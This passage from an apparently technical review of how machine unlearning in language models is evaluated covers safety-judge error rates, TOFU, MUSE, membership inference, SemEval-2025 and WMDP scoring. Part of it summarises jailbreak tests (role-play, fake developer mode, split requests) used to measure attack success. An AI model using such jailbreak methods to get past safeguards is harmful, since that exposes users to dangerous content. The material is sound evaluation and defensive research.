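In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on the first Harry Potter novel and then unlearned part of it. They prompted each model with 200 characters of the book and compared the continuation with the real text using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. They counted a continuation as a leak if its score was above a tenth of the average BLEU score for sentences sampled from the book. On passages used in unlearning, the three models' leak rates fell from 15%, 74% and 81% to 0% or 1%. Diversity was 0.007 in every case because the models mostly repeated one character.

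The leak score also counted text that was not copied. Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B on other books raised its leak rate from 15% to 78%, although the authors describe the new completions as "pure hallucinations" with a Harry Potter theme.

The third experiment used HaluEval, a dataset of questions with correct and invented answers, and the developers unlearned the invented ones. They counted a new answer as a hallucination if its similarity to the invented answer was 10% higher than its similarity to the correct one. Across models and test groups, the hallucination rate fell from between 45.5% and 60% to between 8.5% and 15%. Yao and colleagues take the remaining hallucinations as a sign that hallucinations are harder to unlearn than harmful answers. However, diversity was mostly below 0.1, and an answer with almost no content cannot state a false fact, so the remaining rate is more likely to be scoring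 error. An evaluator can measure this error in advance by scoring blank answers and random strings.

### Keeping the answers readable

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, tried to lower the harmful rate without destroying the text. Their method, selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU), first trains a deliberately bad copy of the model. The copy learns harmful answers, learns to pair harmful prompts with the wrong harmful answers, and moves away from the original model on benign prompts. The developer then subtracts everything the copy learned:

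$$\theta_u=\theta_o-(\theta_{\text{bad}}-\theta_o)$$

where $\theta_o$, $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ and $\theta_u$ are the parameters of the original, the bad copy and the unlearned model. The subtraction is meant to reverse both the harmful training and the drift on benign prompts.

On Llama 2 7B, SKU cut the harmful rate on unseen prompts from 55% to 3.5%, while perplexity rose only from 20 to 23. GA reached 1% with a perplexity above 1,000. The mismatched harmful answers accounted for much of SKU's effect. Without them, the harmful rate on prompts used in unlearning was 28.5% instead of 3%. Liu and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards.

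GPT-4 judged the answers, guided by 21 worked examples covering seven types of answer. Three types counted as harmful: a direct answer, an answer to some other harmful question, and random text containing sensitive words. The other four counted as harmless: blank space, random text without sensitive words, harmless but irrelevant text, and refusals. These rules are clear enough for another evaluator to apply, but they score a refusal the same as blank space.

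The sample size is less clear. Liu and colleagues describe 100 prompts per group, but a rate of 3.5% requires at least 200 scored answers. Without the true number of answers, a reader cannot calculate a confidence interval.

### Exclusive Unlearning and jailbreaks

Unseen prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF are still plain questions. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, also tested disguised ones. Their method needs no forget set of harmful text. The developer specifies only what the model should keep, such as medical instructions, and the model forgets everything else:

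$$L(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

In the first term, $x$ is text the model generated. Minimising this term pushes the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_r$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.6 in most of the main runs.

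Sasaki and colleagues applied the method to four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping either medicine or mathematics. They took 100 harmful questions from one source and 217 from another, then combined each question with 20 jailbreak prompts, including role-play, claims of a special developer mode and requests split into pieces. This produced two jailbreak sets of 2,000 and 4,340 prompts. The attack success rate was the share of answers that ShieldLM, a language model trained to detect unsafe answers, classified as unsafe.

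The comparison methods used the same retain data. Standard unlearning applied GA to 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Eraser also applied GA to these examples, but first added random text before and after each harmful prompt so that the model would not depend on exact wording. SKU used the same examples, and DPO used 40,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.2-1B.

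| Method | 100 plain questions, medicine kept | 217 plain questions, medicine kept | Two jailbreak sets, medicine kept | Two jailbreak sets, mathematics kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% | 8.8% | 52.5%, 51.1% | 52.5%, 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned on retain set only | 16.0% | 19.4% | 48.6%, 52.6% | 73.1%, 71.4% |
| DPO | 2.0% | 2.8% | 6.7%, 5.3% | 16.3%, 12.8% |
| Standard unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0%, 22.9% | 0.6%, 0.4% |
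| Eraser | 0.0% | 0.5% | 17.2%, 16.0% | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| SKU | 5.0% | 6.0% | 11.9%, 10.9% | 8.5%, 6.4% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

When medicine is retained, standard unlearning scores perfectly on plain questions but fails on more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. An evaluator who used only plain questions would rank it above DPO, even though DPO resists jailbreaks much better.

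Sasaki and colleagues conclude that unlearning from listed harmful examples does not generalise well enough to jailbreaks. However, the same method, model and harmful examples gave attack success rates of only 0.6% and 0.4% when the retain set was mathematics. Their plots of internal activations suggest that jailbreak wording moves a harmful request towards ordinary general text, a region that standard unlearning does not reach. Medical instructions may protect more of that region than mathematics problems do, but nobody has tested this explanation. On the largest model, OLMo-2-7B, standard unlearning failed on about 42% of jailbreaks with either retain set.

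These figures also need confidence intervals. Zero harmful answers to 100 questions are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The 2,000 jailbreak prompts are 20 versions of the same 100 questions, so treating them as 2,000 independent tests would make the interval too narrow. Resampling whole questions, each with all its versions, is better. The reported results also use the best of several values of $\lambda$. On OLMo-2-1B, the rate of harmful answers to the 217 plain questions was 10.1% at $\lambda=0.6$ and 0% at the reported 0.95. Choosing $\lambda$ on separate questions would avoid making the result look better than it is.

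### Why the model fine-tuned only on retained data matters

Every method in the table trains the model on new medical or mathematical data in addition to unlearning. The row "fine-tuned on retain set only" shows the effect of that training without unlearning. This model differs from the retain-only model defined earlier because it starts from the original model, so it may still have all of the original's harmful knowledge.

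With medicine kept, the first jailbreak set succeeded in 29.2% of answers from the original OLMo-2-7B. Fine-tuning on the medical data alone weakened the model's existing refusals and raised the rate to 45.9%. Standard unlearning then lowered it to 42.1%. Without the row for the fine-tuned model, a reader would see only the rise from 29.2% to 42.1% and could wrongly conclude that unlearning made the model less safe.

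In the study by Yao and colleagues, by contrast, the models trained on book text gave fewer harmful answers. Because harmless training data can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers, the evaluator should train this comparison model with the same data, number of steps and settings as the unlearned one.

### What Exclusive Unlearning gives up

The method reduces performance on medical tasks only slightly. GPT-5 rated the unlearned Llama-3.2-1B's answers to medical instructions 3.78 out of 5, against 3.79 for the model fine-tuned only on retained data. Performance falls much more on tests outside medicine. OLMo-2-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 71% to 0.4%. Llama-3.2-1B's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four options, fell from 45% to 27%, which is close to chance.

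The method therefore suits a medical assistant but not a general one, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A low attack success rate must also be interpreted differently, because a model that fails on most non-medical questions will fail on harmful ones too, whether or not it treats harmful questions differently. The dangerous requests for such a model are medical, such as how to poison someone without detection. The two question sets were not designed to test these, so an evaluator should add harmful medical requests.

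Sasaki and colleagues also report that the attack success rate rose to about 40% after further fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions, and they conclude that the harmful abilities were suppressed rather than erased.

### How often safety judges are wrong

All these rates depend on a judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) measures how much the choice of judge matters. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had produced under attack. One author had labelled 48 of the answers as harmful.

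| Evaluator | Harmful answers missed, of 48 | Harmless answers flagged, of 992 | Agreement with human labels (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
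| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Some errors come from the evaluator's input. OpenAI Moderation is given only the answer, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Others come from the definition of harm, as when the HarmBench classifier missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The cutoff also affects the measured rate. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above were counted but 1.3% when only scores of 5 were.

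The phrase list is particularly unsuitable for evaluating unlearning because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. A model that outputs only blank space would therefore get an attack success rate of 100%, whereas the rules that Liu and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 would give it 0%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, collected 6,642 human labels and found that four safety judges were on average only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of answers. The choice of answers helps explain the difference between the two studies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators agreed that 918 of the 1,040 answers were harmless, and such easy cases account for much of a judge's apparent accuracy. A judge can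 therefore be good enough to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 5% and still be unreliable on the few answers that determine whether the rate is 1% or 3%.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. For several kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong. Repeated sampling can make the effect of judge errors worse. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and the evaluator counts a prompt as failed if any of 50 answers is flagged. If the errors are independent, a model that gives only harmless answers will fail on about 64% of prompts.

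### A judge trained on the forget set

Yao and colleagues used a classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied their forget set. They expected this to make the classifier accurate. Training on this dataset does expose the classifier to the right kind of question, but it also makes the test depend on the same labels as the unlearning. Unlearning pushes the model away from answers that the dataset's annotators labelled as harmful, and the classifier recognises answers that resemble them. If the annotators overlooked some kind of harm, it will be missing from both the forget set and the classifier's training data, and the harmful rate can reach zero while that harm remains.

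The labels themselves are uncertain. Yao and colleagues trace their classifier to the related dataset and moderation method described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators for that dataset agreed with one another on 81.7% of safe-or-unsafe labels. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that a separate classifier trained on BeaverTails reached an F1 score of 0.87 against human labels, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. That is respectable for ordinary answers, but the original BeaverTails answers came from Alpaca-7B, a working chat model, so the score is a poor guide to accuracy on the broken text of a collapsed model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that defences which produce meaningless output may make judges less reliable still, but did not test any such defences.

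An evaluator can keep such a classifier for comparison with earlier results, but needs to check it against both human labels for a sample of the answers and a second judge trained on different data.

### Correcting the harmful rate

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, a standard formula corrects the rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers that the judge marks as harmful, $q_1$ the share of truly harmful answers that it catches, and $q_0$ the share of truly harmless answers that it passes. The corrected rate is

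$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 45 of 48 harmful answers and passed 972 of 992 harmless ones, so $q_1=0.94$ and $q_0=0.98$. Correcting for these error rates raises a measured harmful-answer rate of 53% only slightly, to 56%, but lowers a measured 3% to 1.1%, because false alarms account for most of the 3%. A measured 1% becomes slightly negative, which the evaluator reports as zero.

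When nearly all the answers are harmless, most scoring errors are false alarms. Human labelling should therefore concentrate on harmless answers, which the evaluator uses to estimate $q_0$. With Llama Guard's error rates, roughly 900 labelled harmless answers would be needed to keep the error from this estimate within one percentage point either way.

The evaluator should also label a sample of answers from each model and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. This matters more in unlearning than in most comparisons because the original model writes fluent answers, while the unlearned one may write fragments. A judge might pass every blank answer but wrongly flag many fluent refusals as harmful.

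### Whether nonsense should count as success

Yao and colleagues count a nonsensical answer to a harmful request as a success. They argue that a developer with only harmful examples has no examples of good answers to train on, and that one harmful reply can do more damage than many helpful ones can make up for. On that view, an empty reply to a request for bomb-making instructions is also a good result.

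The argument holds only for the weakest claim of unlearning, that the model has stopped producing the content. Even then, an empty response is worse for someone in distress who asks about suicide than a refusal that suggests where to find help.

Exclusive Unlearning produces gibberish on forgotten prompts, so Sasaki and colleagues measure how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible tokens. If the spread is even enough, the system discards the text and returns "I can't answer the instruction." They applied the same filter to standard unlearning and Eraser. The filter is sensible in a product, but the judge then scores the model and the filter together, which can hide problems in the model's own output. Anyone who has the model's weights can remove the filter. One of the discarded strings printed in the paper contains the word "suicide", which could count as harmful under the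 rules used for SKU.

The evaluator should save the raw answers before applying any filter and classify each as harmful, harmless and readable, or broken. For each model, the report should give all three shares with intervals, along with the judge's exact prompt, version and cutoff. Plain GA and GA with a fixed refusal, which had the same harmful rates on OPT-1.3B, would then get different results.

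## Scoring recall of private and copyrighted text

A safety classifier cannot detect a leaked phone number or a paragraph copied from a novel, because neither looks harmful. But the evaluator has the true text, so they can measure how closely the model's answer matches it or the probability the model assigns to it. The target is again the retain-only model's score, not zero.

### TOFU's truth ratio

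Word overlap measures only the answer that a model happens to write. A model may answer "Marlow" when asked for Verrill's home town and still consider "Quenby" almost as likely. Maini and colleagues therefore based TOFU's main test on probabilities. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five false answers $\hat a_i$ with the same sentence pattern. For Verrill, the paraphrase could be "Verrill's home town is Quenby", and the false answers would name five other towns. The truth ratio is

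$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that a long answer does not look unlikely merely because it is long. If the false answers average 0.15 and the paraphrase gets 0.60, the ratio is 0.25 and the model prefers the truth. At a ratio of 1 it has no preference. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact training wording especially likely, which would exaggerate what the model knows.

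Averaging over tokens also makes the difference look smaller. Suppose every answer has eight tokens and only one, the town, differs. If the model assigns "Quenby" a hundred times the probability of any other town, the ratio is still $100^{-1/8}=0.56$. No fixed cutoff separates a model that has learned the answer from one that has not, so the evaluator must compare the ratios with those of a retain-only model.

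### Forget quality

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the truth ratios of the two models. Maini and colleagues chose this test because it compares whole distributions, while a t-test compares only averages. The evaluator computes a ratio for every forget-set question with each model. For every possible cutoff, the evaluator then finds the share of each model's ratios that lie at or below it. The test uses the largest gap $D$ between the two shares. For small p-values and a forget set of $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

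$$p\approx 2\exp(-nD^2)$$

Suppose a developer removes Verrill and one other author, who have 40 questions between them. The gap between the models is largest at a cutoff of 0.8, with 14 of the retain-only model's ratios and 22 of the unlearned model's below it. Then $D=8/40=0.2$ and the p-value is 0.40. If both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 40% of the time, so there is no evidence from this test that the models differ. Now suppose that 34 of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.8, because it still assigns higher probability to the true answers. The gap is 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.0001, so the model is clearly different from one never trained on the two authors.

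The same gap gives very different p-values in TOFU's three standard tasks.

| Questions in the forget set | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.2$ | $D=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.0007 | below 0.0001 |
| 400 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

A model can pass the usual 0.05 threshold with a gap of 0.3 on 40 questions, but fail it with a gap of only 0.1 on 400 questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also points out that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. Evaluators should report $D$ with the p-value and compare p-values only between forget sets of the same size.

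The test also compares the ratios without matching them by question. A model that still recalls Verrill's home town but not his parents could have the same distribution of ratios as a retain-only model that guesses the parents correctly but not the town.

### Dependence on the reference answers

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 1% of TOFU. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it dropped to −31.05. An exact test with 40 ratios per model cannot give a score below −22.7, so that last figure must come from a different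 calculation, but the answers printed in the paper show that the model retained the text.

A score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so an evaluator who applied the 0.05 threshold would have rejected this model. The improvement would have misled only an evaluator who reported it without applying the threshold.

Cho and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference answers. Both models write 100 answers to each question, and the evaluator computes

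$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

where $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities under the retain-only and the unlearned model. Identical models score 0. Two retain-only models trained with different random seeds score slightly above 0, which gives a realistic target. On TOFU, many unlearned models were further from the retain-only model than the original had been. This counts against a claim that a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, but not against the weaker claim that it no longer states certain facts.

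Scores on TOFU have risen sharply since 2024, when none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested passed 0.05 on the 40-question task. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.92 and 0.999 on all three tasks for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. AltPO also trains the model on plausible alternative answers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* compared 15 gradient-based configurations and found that only one passed on the 40-question task with a 3-billion-parameter model, which had started to write gibberish under that configuration. Results for the same task evidently depend heavily on the training settings.

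### MUSE's scores for passages and facts

Forget quality uses short answers about invented people. For copyrighted text, the evaluator also needs to know whether the model can reproduce long passages. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues give the model the first $l$ tokens of a passage $x$ from the forget set and compare its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\text{ROUGE-L}\big(f(x_{\le l}),\,x_{>l}\big)$$

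Here $S$ is the forget set and $f$ is the model. The result is an average degree of overlap. For Harry Potter, Yao and colleagues instead computed a leak rate, counting each continuation as either leaked or not.

Knowledge memory (KnowMem) applies the same overlap score to short answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts of the text. For a question about what position the politician Stuart McDonald had taken up, the correct answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". As on TOFU, a wrong answer can overlap heavily with the right one. "The SNP's new leader", for example, would score about 0.75. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the high-scoring answers.

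### Membership inference and privacy leakage

A model's outputs may reveal that it trained on a document even if they never repeat the document's contents. For example, if a company trained a diagnostic model on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person was diagnosed with that disease.

A membership inference attack relies on models usually assigning higher probability to training text than to new text. MUSE uses an attack called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a passage. Even these tokens tend to be fairly likely in text that the model has trained on.

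The evaluator runs the attack on forgotten passages and on held-out passages from the same source that the model never saw. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well the attack separates them. In MUSE's convention, it is the share of pairs in which the forgotten passage surprises the model more than the held-out one. On the News collection, the original model's AUC was close to 0, because nearly every forgotten article surprised it less. The retain-only model's was 0.47, close to the chance level of 0.5. The privacy leakage score expresses the difference from the retain-only model as a percentage:

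$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retain-only}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

A large negative score means the model has forgotten too little. A large positive score means the model assigns the forgotten passages lower probability than text it wasn't trained on, which also reveals that they were in the training data. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and 5%. Their News results include the following, with overlap scores multiplied by 100.

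| Model | Passages (VerbMem) | Questions on forgotten articles | PrivLeak | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retain-only | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| GA with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO, predictions on retain set held close to the original's | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

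NPO with a retain loss almost stopped the model from reproducing articles, but the model's score on questions about them fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. That might satisfy a publisher who objects to copying, but not a person who wants the model to forget a fact. Plain GA has the best privacy score of the unlearned models, just outside the accepted range, because it destroyed the model. When a model assigns the same probability to all text, those probabilities can't be used to identify its training data.

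Lee and colleagues also tested larger and repeated removals. Performance on retained articles fell further as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and again over four successive removal requests. Real deletion requests arrive in sequence, so a good score after one removal is weak evidence of how the model will perform after ten.

A newer method, described in *GROM* (2026), reaches a PrivLeak of −3.80% on News, while NPO and gradient difference remain above 100%. This gap is far too large to be noise, but whether a method falls within the ±5% range is less certain. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely between random samples. With 100 forgotten and 100 held-out passages, sampling error alone can move an AUC near 0.5 by about 0.08 in either direction, or 17 percentage points of PrivLeak. An evaluator would need roughly 1,200 passages of each kind to reduce this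 error to five points.

Sampling error may also explain why PrivLeak and forget quality sometimes disagree. Gupta and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.92 for NPO on the 40-question TOFU task, but a PrivLeak of 29. RMU's PrivLeak was −30 on the 40-question task and 15 on the 400-question task, so RMU appeared to forget too little on the first and too much on the second.

### Synthetic personal data in LUME and SemEval-2025

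Overlap scores suit phone numbers poorly, because one wrong digit makes the answer useless. For LUME, Ramakrishna and colleagues used a template to write five questions about each invented person, such as "What is the birth date of John Smith?", and counted only exact matches, ignoring case. Exact matching gives no credit for stock phrases, but it misses a correct birthday in a different date format. It also counts a phone number with nine of ten digits correct as forgotten, although a caller could find the right number in a few dozen attempts. An evaluator should convert dates and numbers to a common format before scoring and report near misses separately.

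LUME also includes a passage test, in which the evaluator cuts each document at a random point in its second half, has the model continue it and scores the continuation with ROUGE-L. Running both kinds of test on three kinds of document, in both the forget and retain sets, gives twelve scores. SemEval subtracts each forget-set score from 1 so that higher is always better, then takes the harmonic mean of all twelve as the task score.

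The competition added two further measures. One was accuracy on MMLU, for general ability. The other was a membership inference score,

$$1-2\,|\text{AUC}-0.5|$$

which is 1 when the attack does no better than chance and 0 when it separates the two groups perfectly. The attack covered only the Wikipedia biographies, so the score does not show whether a model reveals that it trained on the synthetic personal records.

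The standard methods did badly on LUME's 7-billion-parameter model. GA, gradient difference and a variant of GA that limits changes on the retain set reduced the scores on both forgotten and retained documents to zero at some point in training. NPO preserved more of the model's performance, but the membership attack still succeeded at a high rate after ten passes through the data.

The competition entries did better. Ramakrishna and colleagues list these results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The final score is the plain average of the other three scores.

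| Team | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which used gradient difference but trained only a small set of added weights. The team fed the forget set to the model in chunks, each mixed with a larger sample of retained text. The model lost about a tenth of its original MMLU accuracy of about 0.495.

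SHA256 would have won on the final score, but the organisers excluded it because its MMLU accuracy had dropped almost to the chance level of 0.25. They required models to keep at least 75% of their original MMLU accuracy. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46% loss.

*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combined a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. The combined model's task score is higher than the winner's, but its membership score of 0.048 means an attacker could identify the forgotten biographies almost perfectly. The team concludes that membership and ROUGE scores alone cannot show that unlearning succeeded.

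None of these totals shows how often a model still gave out a phone number. A harmonic mean of 0.827 over twelve scores can include one as low as 0.28, so in the worst case the winning model could still have answered 72% of the questions about personal data it was meant to forget. Evaluators concerned with personal data should report the exact-match rate for each type of detail.

### How much of the text the questions cover

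A score also depends on which facts the questions cover. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured this coverage for MUSE, which has only 100 questions for the 0.8 million tokens of forgotten news. They used a language model to extract facts from the text, each made up of two entities and their relation, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts". They counted a fact as covered if a MUSE question mentioned the same two entities. By this generous measure, the questions covered 193 of 24,763 facts in News (0.78%) and 2,922 of 41,123 in Books (7.11%).

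Many of these facts also appear in the retain set, and the model is supposed to keep them. Removing exact duplicates cut the News facts by 32% and the Books facts by 34%. Of the 2,922 Books facts that the questions covered, only 473 remained, so a retain-only model could have learned most of the covered facts from the fan wiki.

Jiang and colleagues then had a language model write about four questions for each remaining fact, for a total of 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books. They counted an answer as remembered if it contained every word of the reference answer in order.

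| News model | Remembered, MUSE (100 questions) | Remembered, new set (69,609 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 4,688 |
| GA, held close to the original on the retain set | 18 | 3,702 |
| NPO, held close to the original on the retain set | 19 | 3,780 |
| NPO with retain loss | 27 | 4,454 |

The paper emphasises that the new questions revealed over a hundred times as many remembered facts, but there are also about 700 times as many questions, so the relative declines are more informative. The second NPO variant in the table above the SemEval results stays close to the original model. It cut the number of remembered answers by 42% on MUSE's questions but by only 19% on the new ones, so unlearning looked about twice as effective on the smaller set.

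Leaving in the shared facts would have distorted the result in the opposite direction, making unlearning look much worse than it is, because correct answers about them would have counted as failures. With them, the News set had 126,224 questions, and the same NPO model answered 13,315 correctly instead of 3,780. It answered about 17% of the questions on shared facts correctly, against 5% of the others.

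Automatically generated questions also introduce errors. In a manual check, only 76% of the extracted News facts and 61% of the Books facts were accurate, although 91% and 84% of the final answers agreed with the source text. The scoring rule matters even more. When a second model judged whether an answer had the same meaning as the reference, the count for the original News model rose from 4,688 to 23,605. Jiang and colleagues did not run the retain-only model on their questions, so it is unknown how many answers a model could guess.

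### Knowledge beyond the original wording

Asking about every fact in a text would still not test everything a model can learn from it. For example, a model trained on a novel can also write in its style or continue its plot. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common unlearning scores detect such knowledge.

In a first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. Judging by Min-K% Prob, a membership attack, the model seemed to have forgotten less of the fan fiction whose sentences were further from the novel in its internal representation. This is weak evidence that the model still knew about the novel, because it had trained on the fan fiction too, and a membership attack is supposed to recognise training text.

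Their main experiment avoids this problem by generating new sentences:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Have the model continue sentences from the forget set, then rephrase the results repeatedly. Each round favours words that became more likely in the copy and pushes the sentence further from the forget set in the internal representation.
3. Keep only fluent sentences that the copy finds clearly more likely than the original model does, and that are at least 1.5 times as far from the forget set as its own sentences typically are from one another.

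This produces about 100 test sentences that do not repeat the forget set but that a model can partly learn from it. Jia and colleagues used NPO and RMU to make three models unlearn a novel, toxic comments or biosecurity texts. They then scored each of the 18 resulting models in seven ways, including the model's loss, three membership attacks and a relearning test. In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the average score on the new sentences differed from that on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation.

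The problem was much more common for the novel, where 38 of 42 comparisons exceeded that limit, than for the biosecurity texts (22) and toxic comments (17). The new sentences appeared less forgotten than the forget set in 68 of these 77 cases and more forgotten in the other nine. None of the seven scores was consistent across all models and datasets.

The procedure deliberately searches for sentences on which the scores will disagree, so these numbers do not estimate how much knowledge a typical unlearned model keeps. There was also no comparison with a retain-only model, which would never have seen the novel but might assign some of the sentences just as high a probability, since they had to be fluent English. The sentences' link to the forget set is also uncertain. A topic analysis based on word counts placed 87% of them in the novel's five largest topics, but one based on a language model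 placed 63% in none of its topics. The experiment does show that a good score on the forget set does not guarantee a good score on related text.

For private facts, an evaluator can partly close this gap with ordinary questions. Besides rewordings of "Where does Tomas Verrill come from?", the test should include a reversed question, such as "Which novelist comes from Quenby?", and a question that takes a further step, such as "Which other author in the data grew up in the same town?" The evaluator should also ask the retain-only model every question, in order to subtract lucky guesses. One answer per question is still a limited test, because repeated sampling may reveal a fact that the first answer omits.

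## Testing hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice and open questions

Grading an open-ended answer about virology takes an expert. WMDP, a set of expert-written questions on hazardous topics, avoids this by offering the model four options. A program can then score thousands of answers without a judge, but interpreting the resulting accuracy is harder.

### The WMDP protocol

The evaluator gives the model a line naming the subject, a question, four options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:". A harmless version might ask where Tomas Verrill comes from and offer Marlow, Quenby and two other towns. The model gets no worked examples and does not have to write anything. The evaluator reads the probability of each letter as the next token after the prompt $p$, and takes the likeliest letter as the model's choice:

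$$\hat\ell=\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Pr(\ell\mid p)$$

Li and colleagues tested each model before and after unlearning, using standard evaluation software because small changes to a prompt can change the score. With their CUT method, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Yi-34B is a larger model, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on biosecurity and from 45.8% to 29.2% on cybersecurity.

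The usual target is the chance score of 25%, but a guessing model will rarely score exactly that. About 95% of guessing models would score between 22.6% and 27.4% on the 1,273 biosecurity questions, and between 23.1% and 26.9% on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Zephyr's 24.9% on cybersecurity is therefore consistent with guessing, while its 29.3% on biosecurity is slightly above the range for guessing.

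If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)/4$, so

$$k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

By this estimate, Zephyr could answer 54% of the biosecurity questions without guessing before unlearning and 6% afterwards. The estimate is rough because a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options.

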